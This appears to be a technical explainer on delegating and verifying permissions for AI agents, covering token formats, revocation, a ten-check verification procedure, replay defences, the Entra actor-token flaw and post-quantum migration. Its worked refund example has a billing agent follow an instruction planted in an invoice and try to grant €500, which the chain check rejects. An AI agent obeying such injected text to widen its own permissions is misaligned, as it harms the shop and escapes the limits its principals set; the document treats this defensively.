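Niyikiza's and Asor's drafts both use a claim called `del_max_depth`, but they define it differently. A value of 2 allows two hand-overs in Niyikiza's draft but only one in Asor's, which counts the tokens in the chain. A chain that one service accepts could therefore fail at another, although Asor intends the two formats to converge.

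### Three ways to narrow a permission

**Token exchange.** The support runtime sends its token to the authorization server and asks for a narrower one for the billing agent. The server checks the request and signs a new token, which can record who is acting for whom:

```
"sub": "u-5f29c1",
"act": {
  "sub": "billing-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The outer `act` contains the current agent, and the inner one contains the agent before it. According to Asor, the OAuth standard for token exchange lets a service base its decision only on the top-level claims and the current agent. The inner entries just record earlier agents. Any service with the server's public key can verify the token, but not that the server narrowed the permission. The server also has to be online for every hand-over.

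Liu and colleagues extend this method with a signed record of each hand-over. The server must sign the record, and they recommend that the agent passing on the permission sign it too. The agent's signature makes it harder for a compromised server to invent a hand-over on its own, but it only protects services that choose to check it.

**Macaroons.** A macaroon, a kind of token introduced in 2014, lets any holder add a restriction without contacting the issuer. It uses HMAC, a hash function with a secret key. Without the key, nobody can compute HMAC(*key*, *message*) for a new message. The issuer has a secret *K* and starts with an identifier:

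*σ*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

To add a restriction *cᵢ*, called a caveat, the holder uses the previous result as the key:

*σᵢ* = HMAC(*σᵢ*₋₁, *cᵢ*)

The macaroon consists of the identifier, all the caveats in plain text and the last *σ*. The payments service looks up *K*, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the *σ* in the macaroon. It also checks that the request satisfies every caveat. An agent that deletes the last caveat would have to supply *σᵢ*₋₁, which it can't work out from *σᵢ*.

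If the billing agent gets a macaroon with the caveat "amount ≤ 80" and appends "amount ≤ 500", the macaroon still verifies, but the limit stays at 80 because both caveats must hold.

But verifying a macaroon requires *K*, and anyone with *K* can also make one. This is fine if the payments service issues macaroons to the shop and later checks them itself. If the shop issues them, it has to give the payments service the power to forge the shop's permissions. As Niyikiza points out, macaroons also lack proof of possession, so a thief can use a stolen copy.

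**Signed chains.** Niyikiza's tokens replace the shared secret with signatures. The shop's authorization server signs a root token and ties it to the support runtime's key. To pass on part of the permission, the support runtime writes a narrower token that includes the billing runtime's public key and a hash of the root, and signs it with its own key. The billing runtime later presents both tokens to the payments service. Anyone with the shop's public key can check the whole chain, and the authorization server can be offline after signing the root. Biscuit, an earlier format, works similarly but needs a logic engine to evaluate its rules.

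| Method | Who can verify a token | Must the issuer be online to pass it on? | What happens to an attempt to raise €80 to €500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Anyone with the server's public key, but not whether the server narrowed the permission | Yes, every time | The server refuses to issue the token |
| Macaroon | Only someone with the secret key | No | The new caveat has no effect |
| Signed chain | Anyone with the issuer's public key, including each narrowing step | No | The service rejects the chain |

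Signed chains are the best fit for agents that pass work between companies, but they are the least mature. Niyikiza calls the comparison of permissions the novel part of the design, and its formal verification was still in progress in June 2026. Size can also be a problem. In the March version, Niyikiza put a typical token at 1 to 4 KB and warned that two or more together often exceed the 4 to 8 KB that common web proxies accept in a request header.

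### The refund through two hops

At 10:00, the shop's authorization server issues a root token in Niyikiza's format for refunds of up to €100 on order 4711. A minute later, the support runtime passes part of it to the billing agent:

```
{
  "iss": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:jwk-thumbprint:sha-256:pT9wL3kXvB0qHn7RzYcE5mUa2sGd8fJo6iQxWt1NhKs",
  "jti": "b27e90c4-5d1a-4f36-8e0b-91c7da43f652",
  "iat": 1796464860,
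  "exp": 1796465040,
  "del_depth": 1,
  "del_max_depth": 2,
  "par_hash": "m8Xc3RvTz6KqWn1YbHs9Ld4PfJg7uEa2oViQx5tBk0Y",
  "cnf": {
    "jwk": {
      "kty": "OKP",
      "crv": "Ed25519",
      "x": "Zk4mQ7tYc2HsV9bNpR1xLw8dJf6uGa3eTi5oKvXq0WE"
    }
  },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
      "tools": {
        "https://payments.example/refunds": {
          "order": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "order-4711" },
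          "currency": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "EUR" },
          "amount": { "constraint_type": "range", "min": 0, "max": 80 }
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The long string in `iss` is the hash of the support runtime's public key, so the payments service can verify that the holder of the root token signed this token. `par_hash` identifies the root token, and `cnf` contains the billing runtime's key.

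The billing agent then reads an invoice with a planted instruction and tries to give a third program, a payout agent, permission for €500. A careful runtime would refuse to sign this. Suppose that the billing runtime signs it anyway:

| | Root token | Billing agent's token | Payout agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Authorization server | Support runtime | Billing runtime |
| Works with the key of | Support runtime | Billing runtime | Payout runtime |
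| Order | 4711 | 4711 | 4711 |
| Maximum refund | €100 | €80 | €500 |
| Expires | 10:05 | 10:04 | 10:04 |
| Depth (maximum 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Within its parent's limits? | Has no parent | Yes | No, because 500 > 80 |

If the billing agent requests a refund of €80 at 10:02, the payments service checks the chain as follows:

1. It verifies the root token with the shop's public key.
2. It verifies the billing agent's token with the key in the root token, and compares `par_hash` with the hash of the root.
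3. It checks that the depth has risen by exactly one and has not passed the maximum, and that 10:04 is no later than 10:05.
4. It checks that the child has the same tool and the same three fields as the root, and that each limit is at least as tight. 80 ≤ 100, so the amount passes.
5. It checks the request for €80 against the child's limits.
6. It verifies a fresh proof, signed with the billing runtime's key, that contains the tool and the exact arguments.

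The payout agent's chain passes the signature, hash, depth and expiry checks and fails only at step 4. The payments service rejects the whole chain, even if the payout agent asks for just €50. The billing agent can still use its own token for up to €80, since a failed attempt doesn't cancel anything.

The fields must match exactly because the root token defines what a permitted request looks like. If the billing agent's token had an extra field such as `note`, it would allow requests that the root forbids.

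As with the spending cap in Kroehl's format, the limit applies to each request, not to the total. Passing the permission on makes this worse because the support agent keeps its own permission, so it could refund €100 and the billing agent another €80. If it gave five billing agents €80 each, all five tokens would satisfy the subset rule and together allow €400. The payments service therefore has to keep a running total for the root token that includes every refund made under any of its descendants.

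### Withdrawing a permission that others have passed on

If the supervisor withdraws the refund permission at 10:01, the billing agent's permission should end as well. The expiry rule ensures that it ends by 10:05. It can end sooner only if the service learns about the withdrawal.

In a signed chain, the authorization server has no record of the tokens that agents derive, and it doesn't need one to revoke them. Every chain contains the root token, so a service that checks the root's status will refuse all its descendants once the root is revoked. Asor does this with status lists. Each token can point to an entry in a list, and the service checks every token in the chain against its stored copies and refuses the request if any token has been revoked. Niyikiza leaves out revocation and relies on short lifetimes, but suggests that a companion document may add it.

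Revocation makes little difference for the refund. The status list from the earlier example can take two minutes to reach the service, so the withdrawal arrives by 10:03, and the billing agent's token expires at 10:04 anyway. Revocation matters far more for a permission that covers a whole day's backlog.

Cancelling only the billing agent's branch is harder. The support runtime signed that token, so somebody has to publish the token's status on the runtime's behalf. A runtime on a laptop can't reliably publish it itself. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) uses a central delegation server instead. As Asor describes it, the server stores the whole tree of permissions and can refuse a revoked agent and all its descendants at once. However, the server has to be reachable for this to work.

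Liu and colleagues add a stricter condition, under which the whole chain becomes invalid if the identity token of any agent in it has expired or been revoked. This cuts off a compromised agent quickly, but it can also stop a legitimate job when the token of an agent that has already finished its part expires.

The hash of the parent also matters for withdrawal, because it ties a child token to one parent. Suppose the support runtime holds similar permissions from two supervisors, and one supervisor withdraws. Without the hash, an agent could present a child token from the withdrawn permission under the other supervisor's permission, and every signature and limit check might still pass.

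Neil (2026) raised a different objection on the OAuth mailing list. The parent permission stays valid after it is narrowed, and the billing agent has a copy of it because it must present the whole chain. The billing agent can't use the parent at the payments service because it lacks the key to sign the proof that the root token requires. But Neil asked about sending the parent back to another agent, and Niyikiza's checks take place at the service, so agents that accept tokens from each other need to ask for the same proof. The support agent, which has the key, keeps its full €100 permission until the root expires or the shop revokes it.

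### Why chains across organisations remain unsettled

A service can verify a signed chain even when it doesn't know an intermediary. If the billing agent belongs to an outside accounting firm, the payments service doesn't need to know the firm, because it starts checking the chain from the shop's key. Verification is harder when the service doesn't know the shop either.

Reece splits this problem in two. A service can obtain an unknown company's public key automatically, for instance from a published address. Establishing that the key belongs to the real company takes an initial act of trust that no protocol removes. Later key changes can build on that first contact, so the service takes this risk only once per company.

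Withdrawals of permission also have to reach services in other companies. Reece proposes that a service decide without calling the issuer, using stored status information, and refuse requests when that information is older than a known maximum age. This makes the risk measurable, but the service still has to choose between accepting older information and refusing requests more often.

The principal's identity can also be lost as the permission is passed on. Niyikiza deliberately omits `sub` because any agent in the chain could put any value in it. The payments service can then see which keys passed on the permission, but not for which supervisor. Asor requires `sub` but doesn't include it in the comparison between parent and child. Reece wants the service to be able to verify that no intermediate agent has swapped the person and that this person is entitled to the particular order. Otherwise,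 an agent with a general refund permission could use it for somebody else's customer.

A requirement for human approval can disappear in the same way. If the shop requires a supervisor's approval above €50, that requirement has to be passed on with the permission, and no agent should be able to remove it. Two outside teams reported on how far their systems met Reece's requirements for such approvals, and neither system could yet pass this condition along the whole chain. Reece reports having a system that meets all the requirements but has not published the details.

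Several individuals have proposed formats, including Niyikiza and Asor. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) puts a chain of steps, each narrowing the permission, in a request header. *Layered Delegation Mapping* (Rampalli, 2026) compares two candidate mechanisms from the WIMSE discussion and finds that they address different layers of the problem, so they may be complementary. A payments company still can't expect its next customer to use any particular one of these formats.

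Companies that already work together have a more practical option. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method behind ID-JAG. The runtime exchanges its token at its own company's server for a signed grant, then exchanges the grant at the other company's server for an access token. Both servers have to be online, and the second has to trust the first in advance. The shop and its payments company can arrange this because they have a contract, but an agent can't arrange it with a supplier it has just found through a web search.

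## Checking an attestation at the service

The payments company has a contract with the shop, so it can decide in advance whose signatures to accept and for what. When the refund request arrives, the payments service compares it with those decisions. It refuses the request if any of the ten checks below fails, or if it can't complete one.

### The procedure

1. **Find the issuer on a list that the service keeps.** The service reads `iss` and looks for an exact match. Anyone can generate a key pair and sign a permission with it, so a signature from an unlisted issuer is worthless.
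2. **Get the issuer's public keys** from the address in the list entry, or from a recent copy, and pick the one that matches `kid`. A JWT header can also contain an address for fetching keys. A service that used that address could download a forger's keys, and the forged signature would then verify.
3. **Check that the list allows this algorithm for this issuer.** The sender writes the header, and JWTs allow the value "none" for a token without a signature. A forger can also change the header to HMAC, which uses the same secret to create and check a code. A careless program then takes the issuer's public key as the secret, and the forger knows that key too. Coetzee therefore has the service take the algorithm from its own registry and not from the token.
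4. **Verify the signature over the exact bytes received.** So far the service has used the token's contents only to look things up. From here on, it can treat the claims as the issuer's.
5. **Check the issuer, audience and times.** The verified `iss` must belong to the key's owner, `aud` must be this service, and the current time must lie between `iat` and `exp`, give or take the clock allowance. Otherwise a genuine permission for another company, or from last month, would pass.
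6. **Verify that the sender has the private key.** The hash of the public key in the proof must equal the value in `cnf`, and the proof must match the request's method, address and attestation. This stops someone who has copied only the attestation.
7. **Refuse a proof that the service has already seen.** Someone who copies a whole request has both a genuine attestation and a genuine proof.
8. **Check any delegation chain and the revocation status.** No token in the chain may be wider than its parent, and the issuer must not have withdrawn any of them. The key for step 6 comes from the last token in the chain, so step 6 counts only once the service has verified every signature in the chain.
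9. **Compare the permission with the request the service is about to carry out.** An agent with a valid permission can still ask for something else.
10. **Apply the service's own policy.** The issuer decides what the agent may request, but the service may have its own reasons to refuse. The payments service might know, for example, that the customer paid only €60 for the order.

All ten checks must pass, so their order doesn't affect the verdict. Ganesan, for example, has the service look for revoked credentials first. Ganesan also lets a service hand the policy checks to its identity provider, but the service must do the cryptographic checks itself.

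Some software lets a developer turn verification off. The documentation of ATH Protocol, a system for registering agents and getting users' consent, describes a setting that makes the server accept any text as an agent's attestation. The setting is meant only for development, but the project's demonstration code turns it on, and developers often copy such code. A service can protect itself by refusing to start in production with such a setting enabled.

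### The refund, checked

At 10:02, the support runtime sends the attestation, its DPoP proof and a request to refund €80 on order 4711.

| Step | What the payments service finds |
|---|---|
| 1. Issuer | `https://auth.shop.example` is on its list |
| 2. Keys | Its stored copy of the shop's keys contains `shop-key-7` |
| 3. Algorithm | The list allows ES256 for this shop |
| 4. Signature | The signature verifies |
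| 5. Issuer, audience, times | The key belongs to the shop, the audience is `https://payments.example`, and the attestation is valid until 10:05 |
| 6. Key possession | The key's hash equals `jkt`, and the proof matches the request and the attestation |
| 7. Repeats | The proof's identifier is new |
| 8. Chain and revocation | There is no chain, and the shop's server confirms that the attestation is still active |
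| 9. Scope | The action, order and currency match, and €0 already refunded plus €80 is within €100 |
| 10. Own policy | The customer paid €120 for the order and has had no refund |

The payments service then sends the money.

In step 9, the service has to check the running total and reserve the requested amount in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, if two €80 requests arrive at the same moment, it may read a running total of €0 for both and pay €160. If the payment fails, the service has to release the reservation.

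If scope strings are broad, the service also needs a table of the addresses each scope covers. ATH Protocol warns developers not to let a permission to read products give access to the addresses for orders.

Coetzee's tokens can contain a hash of one declared action, with its parameters and target. The service computes the same hash from the actual request and refuses the request if they differ. This works only if the issuer and the service turn the same request into the same bytes, so that "80" and "80.0" don't produce different hashes. A request with two `amount` fields is worse, because one program may read the first and another the second. The hash could then match while the service pays an amount nobody approved. Coetzee ranks such mismatches as the most likely serious risk in the design. The draft requires both sides to use the same code for this step, write amounts of money as text,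 and reject duplicate fields.

### Seven requests that should fail

| Change to the request | Step that catches it | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The attestation is for `https://parcels.example` | 5 | The audience is another company |
| The request arrives at 10:09 | 5 | The attestation expired at 10:05, and even a three-minute clock allowance ended at 10:08 |
| A thief copies the attestation and signs a proof with a different key | 6 | The hash of the thief's key differs from `jkt` |
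| Someone resends the whole request 20 seconds later | 7 | The service has already seen this proof |
| The issuer is `https://auth.sh0p.example`, with a zero | 1 | This issuer is not on the list |
| The agent asks for €180 | 9 | The limit is €100 |
| The payout agent presents its €500 token and asks for €50 | 8 | The parent token allows only €80 |

Every signature in these seven requests is mathematically valid. The impostor with the zero and the thief each signed with their own key. A service that only checked each signature against the key the sender supplied would accept all seven.

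A chain can also widen when a token leaves out a limit. If the billing agent's token doesn't mention an amount, a service that reads only that token will find no maximum. Under Niyikiza's rules, the service rejects the chain because the fields no longer match. Under Coetzee's, it accepts the chain but applies the limit from the nearest earlier token that has one, so the refund still can't exceed €100.

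### Issuer lists and keys

An entry on the payments service's list could look like this:

```
"https://auth.shop.example": {
  "metadata": "https://auth.shop.example/.well-known/oauth-authorization-server",
  "algorithms": ["ES256"],
  "merchant": "shop-018",
  "permission_types": ["https://payments.example/types/refund"],
  "max_lifetime_seconds": 300
}
```

The `merchant` field limits this issuer to one shop's account, and `permission_types` limits it to refunds. If the shop's server signed a permission to change the shop's bank details, the payments service would refuse it even though the signature is valid. The last field lets the service refuse a permission that lasts longer than the two companies agreed on.

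The metadata address leads to a public description of the authorization server. Kasselman and colleagues describe how agents can use it to find a server's addresses and capabilities. Services can also use its `jwks_uri` field, which gives the address of the server's current public keys.

This discovery only finds the keys of an issuer that the service already trusts. The impostor with the zero can publish a correct description of its own server. The keys are also only as safe as the shop's website, because someone who takes over the domain can publish new ones.

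The service keeps a copy of the shop's keys, perhaps for an hour, because fetching them for every request would be slow and would stop refunds whenever the shop's server was down. If the shop withdraws a key, the service may still accept it until that copy expires.

In a planned key change, the shop publishes the new key before signing with it and keeps the old key available until the last attestation signed with the old key has expired. If the service receives a token with an unknown `kid`, it can fetch the key list again early. It should limit these early fetches, perhaps to one a minute per issuer. Otherwise an attacker could send thousands of tokens with invented key names and make the payments service flood the shop's server with requests.

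Two shops can give their keys the same name, such as `shop-key-7`. If a service stores keys by name alone, one shop's key could overwrite the other's, or verify a token that names the other shop as its issuer. *A Core Acceptance Profile for Session-Bound Agent Identity* (Okutomi, 2026) therefore requires services to store each key with its issuer, purpose and algorithm, among other things. The document is an individual's draft of what a service must compare before it accepts an agent.

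### Remembering used proofs

The memory needed for used proofs depends on the traffic. If *R* is the number of requests per second and *W* the number of seconds for which a proof is good, the service has to store

*N* = *R* × *W*

identifiers. At 2,000 requests a second and 60 seconds, that is 120,000. A 256-bit hash takes 32 bytes, so the identifiers need 3.84 MB, or about 4 MB, plus some overhead for searching them. With a five-minute limit, which ATH Protocol uses for an agent's signed attestation, the figures would be 600,000 identifiers and about 19 MB. Even a small server has that much memory to spare.

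Hashing keeps each entry at 32 bytes, however much data is hashed. Okutomi hashes the permission, the audience, the connection, the request's context and a random value. For DPoP, the runtime's key and the proof's `jti` are enough.

The service must also allow for clocks that run fast. If proofs are valid for 60 seconds from their timestamp and the service accepts timestamps up to five seconds in the future, a proof can be valid for 65 seconds after it arrives. A service that deleted its record of the proof after 60 seconds would accept a copy during the last five.

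Sharing the record of identifiers between machines is harder than storing it. Either all the machines that handle refunds must use the same record, or the service must send all requests signed with one key to the same machine. The service must also look up and record each identifier in one indivisible operation, or two copies that arrive together will both pass.

If a machine loses its record when it restarts, it can refuse all proofs dated earlier than the restart time plus the clock allowance, and let honest runtimes sign new ones. When the record is unavailable, Okutomi's draft requires the service to refuse one-time actions that would have a further effect if repeated, unless its policy provides a safer alternative. The draft also forbids accepting an agent's identity on data sent in the first message of a resumed TLS connection, before the handshake is complete, because attackers can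 replay that data.

The replay memory does not catch a legitimate retry that carries a new proof. If the service's reply gets lost, the runtime may sign a new proof and request the same €40 refund again. The two requests have different identifiers and together stay within the €100 limit, so the customer gets €80. To prevent this, the runtime can give each intended refund its own number and repeat that number when it retries. The payments service then returns the earlier result instead of paying again.

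### Valid in the wrong context

Okutomi calls it "context diversion" when a service accepts genuine credentials for something it didn't mean to allow. Each check may succeed separately, but the results don't belong to the same interaction. The mix-up can involve the wrong service, tenant or session.

If the payments company handles refunds and payroll at the same address, and both programs accept the audience `https://payments.example`, a refund attestation passes the audience check at the payroll program. Giving each program its own audience prevents this. Strictly comparing the permission's type in step 9 also prevents it, but only if every program does so.

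A **tenant** is one customer's separate area in a system that many customers share. Another shop that uses the payments company could sign a valid attestation for a refund on order 4711, with an issuer on the list and the right audience. The payments service therefore has to check that the issuer may act for the merchant that owns the order. In this case, order 4711 belongs to `shop-018`, and the issuer may act only for a different merchant.

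If an attacker writes `merchant: shop-018` in both the request and the other shop's attestation, the two values match and a service that compares only them will accept the match. Okutomi therefore distinguishes observed values, which arrive with the request, from expected values, which come from the service's own records. In this example, the expected value is the merchant in the issuer's list entry, which the service compares with the owner of the order in its own database.

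The draft also forbids a service from correcting values when it compares them, for instance by treating "Shop 18" as `shop-018` or by letting a language model decide what a name means.

To prevent relay attacks, Okutomi ties the runtime's proof to the connection. In a relay attack, the attacker gets a runtime to connect to it, then passes the runtime's signed messages to the real service over a second connection. Both ends of a TLS connection can compute a value unique to that connection, and the runtime signs a hash based on this value. The service computes the hash from its own end and compares it with the signed one. The hashes differ if an attacker is relaying messages, because the runtime and the service are on different connections.

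Under these rules, the payments service would have to refuse the refund in the example, because an ordinary DPoP proof contains no such hash. The rules are also hard to apply when a proxy decrypts the traffic before it reaches the service, and Okutomi leaves that case to a separate specification. For most refunds, a proof that contains the service's exact address is a reasonable substitute. A runtime that addresses its request to the attacker's site writes that site's address in the proof, so the payments service rejects the proof.

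When several tasks share one connection, Okutomi also requires a separate task identifier and random value for each. Otherwise, a proof made for one complaint could support a request about another.

### A missing check in Microsoft Entra

In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, which many companies use to manage their staff's accounts and logins. An older interface for managing accounts accepted "actor tokens", which Microsoft's own programs used to act for users at other Microsoft services, but it did not properly check which tenant the tokens came from (Mollema, *One Token to rule them all*, 2025).

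A token from Mollema's own test tenant therefore worked in other companies' tenants, where its holder could act as any user, including the most powerful administrators. Mollema believes this applied to every tenant in the world, except probably those in separate national clouds, but he tested it only in tenants he had permission to use.

The token had a genuine signature from Microsoft, was meant for this interface and had not expired. But the interface did not check that the token came from the tenant whose data the sender wanted. In the refund example, the payments service would make the same mistake if it accepted one listed shop's signature for another shop's order.

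Other weaknesses in the design made the error worse. The actor token was signed, but the statement of which user the program was acting for was not, so anyone who held an actor token could choose which user to name. The tokens lasted 24 hours, could not be revoked, and bypassed the access rules that customers had set. Microsoft did not log the tokens it issued, and the interface did not log who read data through it.

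Microsoft fixed the error worldwide on 17 July, three days after Mollema reported it, and later restricted who could obtain such tokens for this interface. Microsoft's official record of the flaw, *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), lists it as CVE-2025-55241, classes it as improper authentication and gives it the maximum severity score of 10.0.

According to Mollema, Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal data. Customers couldn't confirm this, because an attacker could have read their data without leaving a trace in their logs. Microsoft told customers in its notice that they did not need to do anything, which was true of the repair itself. SecurityWeek objected that the notice disguised how serious the threat had been.

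Mollema found the flaw by changing the tenant in a request and expecting a refusal. Any service with several customers can run this test automatically, using a valid attestation from one test customer to request another's data. Okutomi's draft lists similar cases that a service must refuse, such as a valid proof from a different connection.

### Choosing and changing signature algorithms

The refund attestation uses ES256, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. On 5 December 2026, the date of the example, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so better programming can't remove them.

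The statement names no algorithms, so a payments company can't tell from it whether ES256 is affected. It describes no immediate threat to the public and excludes NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Both companies have nevertheless moved up their own switch to these standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Three days earlier, the NSA, which handles US signals intelligence and protects national security systems, had issued a statement with two other agencies. They found no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that the NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use.

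A payments company therefore has no publicly known reason to stop accepting ES256 today, but it should be able to stop at short notice. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), NIST's plan for the change, identifies the vulnerable standards and their replacements. The main replacement for signatures is ML-DSA, which relies on lattice mathematics.

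The post-quantum signature schemes meant to replace current ones may also need replacing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that a Claude model had helped find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system was using. In November, Anthropic shared a new attack on some lattice problems, which it says is unrelated to the weaknesses in the December statement.

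CIRG, a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs a large quantum computer. The attack also takes vastly more computation against ML-DSA than the best earlier attacks. But CIRG expects it to improve, and advises organisations to continue the switch, use the highest security level they can, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and build systems in which they can replace a scheme quickly. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) similarly treats the ability to replace schemes quickly, rather than faith in any one algorithm, as the measure of readiness.

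The payments service can prepare as follows:

1. List every signature it relies on. The refund involves the shop's signature on the attestation, the runtime's signature on the proof, and the certificates behind the encrypted connections. If only the first changes, someone who can forge the shop's web certificate could still supply false keys.
2. Install software that can verify the new scheme before any issuer uses it, and keep the allowed algorithms in each issuer's list entry, where staff can change them without a new release.
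3. Ask the shop to publish a new key next to the old one, and accept both for a short time.
4. Remove the old algorithm from the list once the last old attestation has expired.

The fourth step provides the protection, because as long as the payments service accepts ES256 from the shop, anyone who can forge ES256 signatures can forge the shop's permissions, even if the shop has stopped using it. With five-minute attestations and a three-minute clock allowance, the service can remove ES256 eight minutes after the shop last signs with it. Coetzee points out this advantage of short-lived tokens. Mandates that last for months take longer to replace, because people have to sign them again with new keys.

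Coetzee also supports hybrid tokens, which have both an elliptic-curve signature and an ML-DSA signature. The service's own settings determine whether one or both must be valid. If it accepts either one, a forger needs to break only the weaker scheme, so this setting is suitable only for a transition. If it requires both, the token stays safe as long as one scheme is unbroken. In either case, the service rejects a token that is missing a signature.

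Size is the main practical obstacle to using ML-DSA. An ES256 signature is 64 bytes, while an ML-DSA signature at the highest security level is 4,627 bytes. Text encoding increases the attestation's signature to about 6.2 KB. A DPoP proof also contains the public key, so it would exceed 10 KB. Common web proxies would often reject headers this large, so the shop and the payments company would have to raise their proxies' limits, choose a lower security level, or send the tokens in the request body.

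### What a passed check proves

| Claim about the €80 refund | After all ten checks pass |
|---|---|
| The shop's key signed this permission | Proved, unless someone can forge the signature |
| The runtime's key signed a proof for this service in the last minute | Proved, but not which program asked for the signature |
| The request fits the permission and the service's own rules | Proved for the request as the service received it |
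| The permission still stands | Proved as of the issuer's last answer |
| The supervisor approved the refund | The service has only the shop's word for this |
| The runtime is running the software that the shop installed | Not checked |
| The customer's complaint is genuine, and the agent understood it | Not checked |

The third row covers only the request as received because a DPoP proof does not protect the amount in transit, whereas an HTTP message signature over the content does.

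Coetzee acknowledges that the tokens can't stop an agent from doing harm that its permission allows, or protect against a compromised issuer with access to the signing key. Okutomi likewise excludes a malicious issuer that the service trusts, and a service that an attacker fully controls.

The payments service may have to show months later that it was right to pay. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log only a token's identifier or hash, because logs leak. But a hash can't show what the shop permitted unless somebody still has the attestation. The payments service can store the full attestation in a restricted archive, since nobody can use it after it expires. It also needs to keep trustworthy evidence of the date and the shop's public key, which the shop may since have removed from its website. Without evidence of the date, if someone later breaks ES256, the shop could argue that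 the attestation is a recent forgery.

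## Checking the runtime that vouches for the agent

The payments service's ten checks on the €80 refund don't show which software the shop's runtime is running. If malware has replaced the runtime's program and can still use the runtime's key, the request looks the same. Remote attestation can expose the change because hardware in the runtime's machine signs a record of the software the machine loaded. Of Ganesan's four assurance levels, only AL3 includes such evidence about the runtime.

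### From measurement to decision

The drafts on attested agents build on a model from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. This IETF document defines roles and messages but no protocol.

| Role in RATS | In the refund | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The machine that runs the shop's runtime | Produces signed evidence about its software |
| Endorser | The maker of the machine's processor | Vouches for the processor's signing key |
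| Reference value provider | The runtime's developer | Supplies the hashes of approved versions |
| Verifier | A checking service, perhaps run by the cloud provider | Compares the evidence with those hashes |
| Relying party | The payments service | Decides what to do with the result |

For the refund, the exchange would go like this:

1. **Measure.** When the machine starts, code in permanent memory hashes the program that loads the operating system, and only then runs it. That program hashes the core of the operating system, which in turn hashes the runtime. Altered software therefore starts too late to keep its own hash out of the record.
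2. **Challenge.** At 10:02, the payments service sends the machine a random nonce.
3. **Sign.** The trusted hardware signs the measurements together with the nonce, using an attestation key that should never leave the chip.
4. **Compare.** The verifier checks the signature, the processor maker's certificate for the key, and the nonce. It then compares the measurements with the approved values and signs a result.
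5. **Decide.** The payments service applies its own rules to the result. It might refuse the refund, or accept it only up to €20.

Many machines combine the measurements in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. To record a program with code *c*, the hardware replaces the register's value *R* with

*R*′ = *H*(*R*, *H*(*c*))

The final value depends on every recorded program and on their order. With nonce *n* and attestation key *ak*, the signature in step 3 is

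*σ* = Sign(*ak*, *H*(*R*, *n*))

The nonce stops anyone from replaying last week's evidence, but it shows only that the signature is recent, not when the measurement was taken. If the machine started on Monday and an attacker broke into the running program on Wednesday, the hardware will still sign Monday's measurement on Friday with a fresh nonce. Birkholz and colleagues also allow signed timestamps, but many trusted execution environments have no trustworthy clock of their own.

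The payments service and the verifier have to agree on which of them checks the nonce. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation* (2026) describes two arrangements. The service can give its nonce to the verifier, or the verifier can copy the nonce from the evidence into its result for the service to compare. If each relies on the other to do the comparison, old evidence will pass.

The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the payments service, which forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence directly to the verifier and then shows the signed result to any number of services. A passport saves work when an agent uses many services, and those services don't see details that could help an attacker, such as firmware versions. But the result is older each time it is reused. If the shop's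 authorization server checks the evidence before it issues the refund attestation, the payments service has to trust that the server did so.

### Tying the evidence to the signing key

Suppose an attacker has infected the shop's machine and also controls a clean machine with the approved runtime. When the payments service sends its nonce, the infected machine relays it to the clean one, which returns genuine, fresh evidence. The infected machine forwards this evidence and signs the refund request with the shop's runtime key. The evidence and the request both pass verification, although they come from different machines.

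Reddy, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)*, call this key substitution. It works whenever a service checks the evidence and the signing key separately. Their remedy is to have the hardware sign the runtime's public key *pk* as well:

*σ* = Sign(*ak*, *H*(*R*, *n*, *pk*))

They put the key into an Entity Attestation Token, or EAT. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, define this as a JWT, or its compact binary equivalent, with claims about the state of a device. In simplified form, the evidence for the refund could look like this:

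```
{
  "eat_nonce": "T8vRk2LpXw5QnZ0d",
  "iat": 1796464915,
  "exp": 1796464975,
  "dbgstat": "disabled-since-boot",
  "measurement": "uB6yNf3ZkQ0sXw8LdCr2HpVj7MtGa5EoRi1WcTx9KnY",
  "cnf": {
    "jwk": {
      "kty": "EC",
      "crv": "P-256",
      "x": "Qd7sKf2mXv9LpRt4HcYw1Bn8GzJe5Ua3oTi6VkM0WsE",
      "y": "h3NxZc8rTq1FvYb6LmWd0KjPg5Ru9SaEi4oXt7HnB2k"
    }
  },
  "key-attributes": {
    "local": true,
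    "extractable": false,
    "never_extractable": true
  }
}
```

The `dbgstat` claim gives the machine's debug status. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, makes this claim mandatory in its version of the token. A machine in debug mode can load exactly the approved software and still let its owner inspect its internal state.

The payments service now has three copies of the key or its hash to compare. The key in the evidence (*pk*ₑ), the `jkt` value in the refund attestation and the key that signed the request's proof (*pk*ₚ) must all agree:

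*H*(*pk*ₑ) = `jkt` = *H*(*pk*ₚ)

The relay now fails, because the clean machine's evidence contains the clean machine's key.

This comparison helps only if the key can't leave the measured environment, which `key-attributes` is meant to show. `extractable: false` alone is not enough, because someone may have copied the key before the setting changed. `never_extractable` rules that out, and `local` means the environment created the key.

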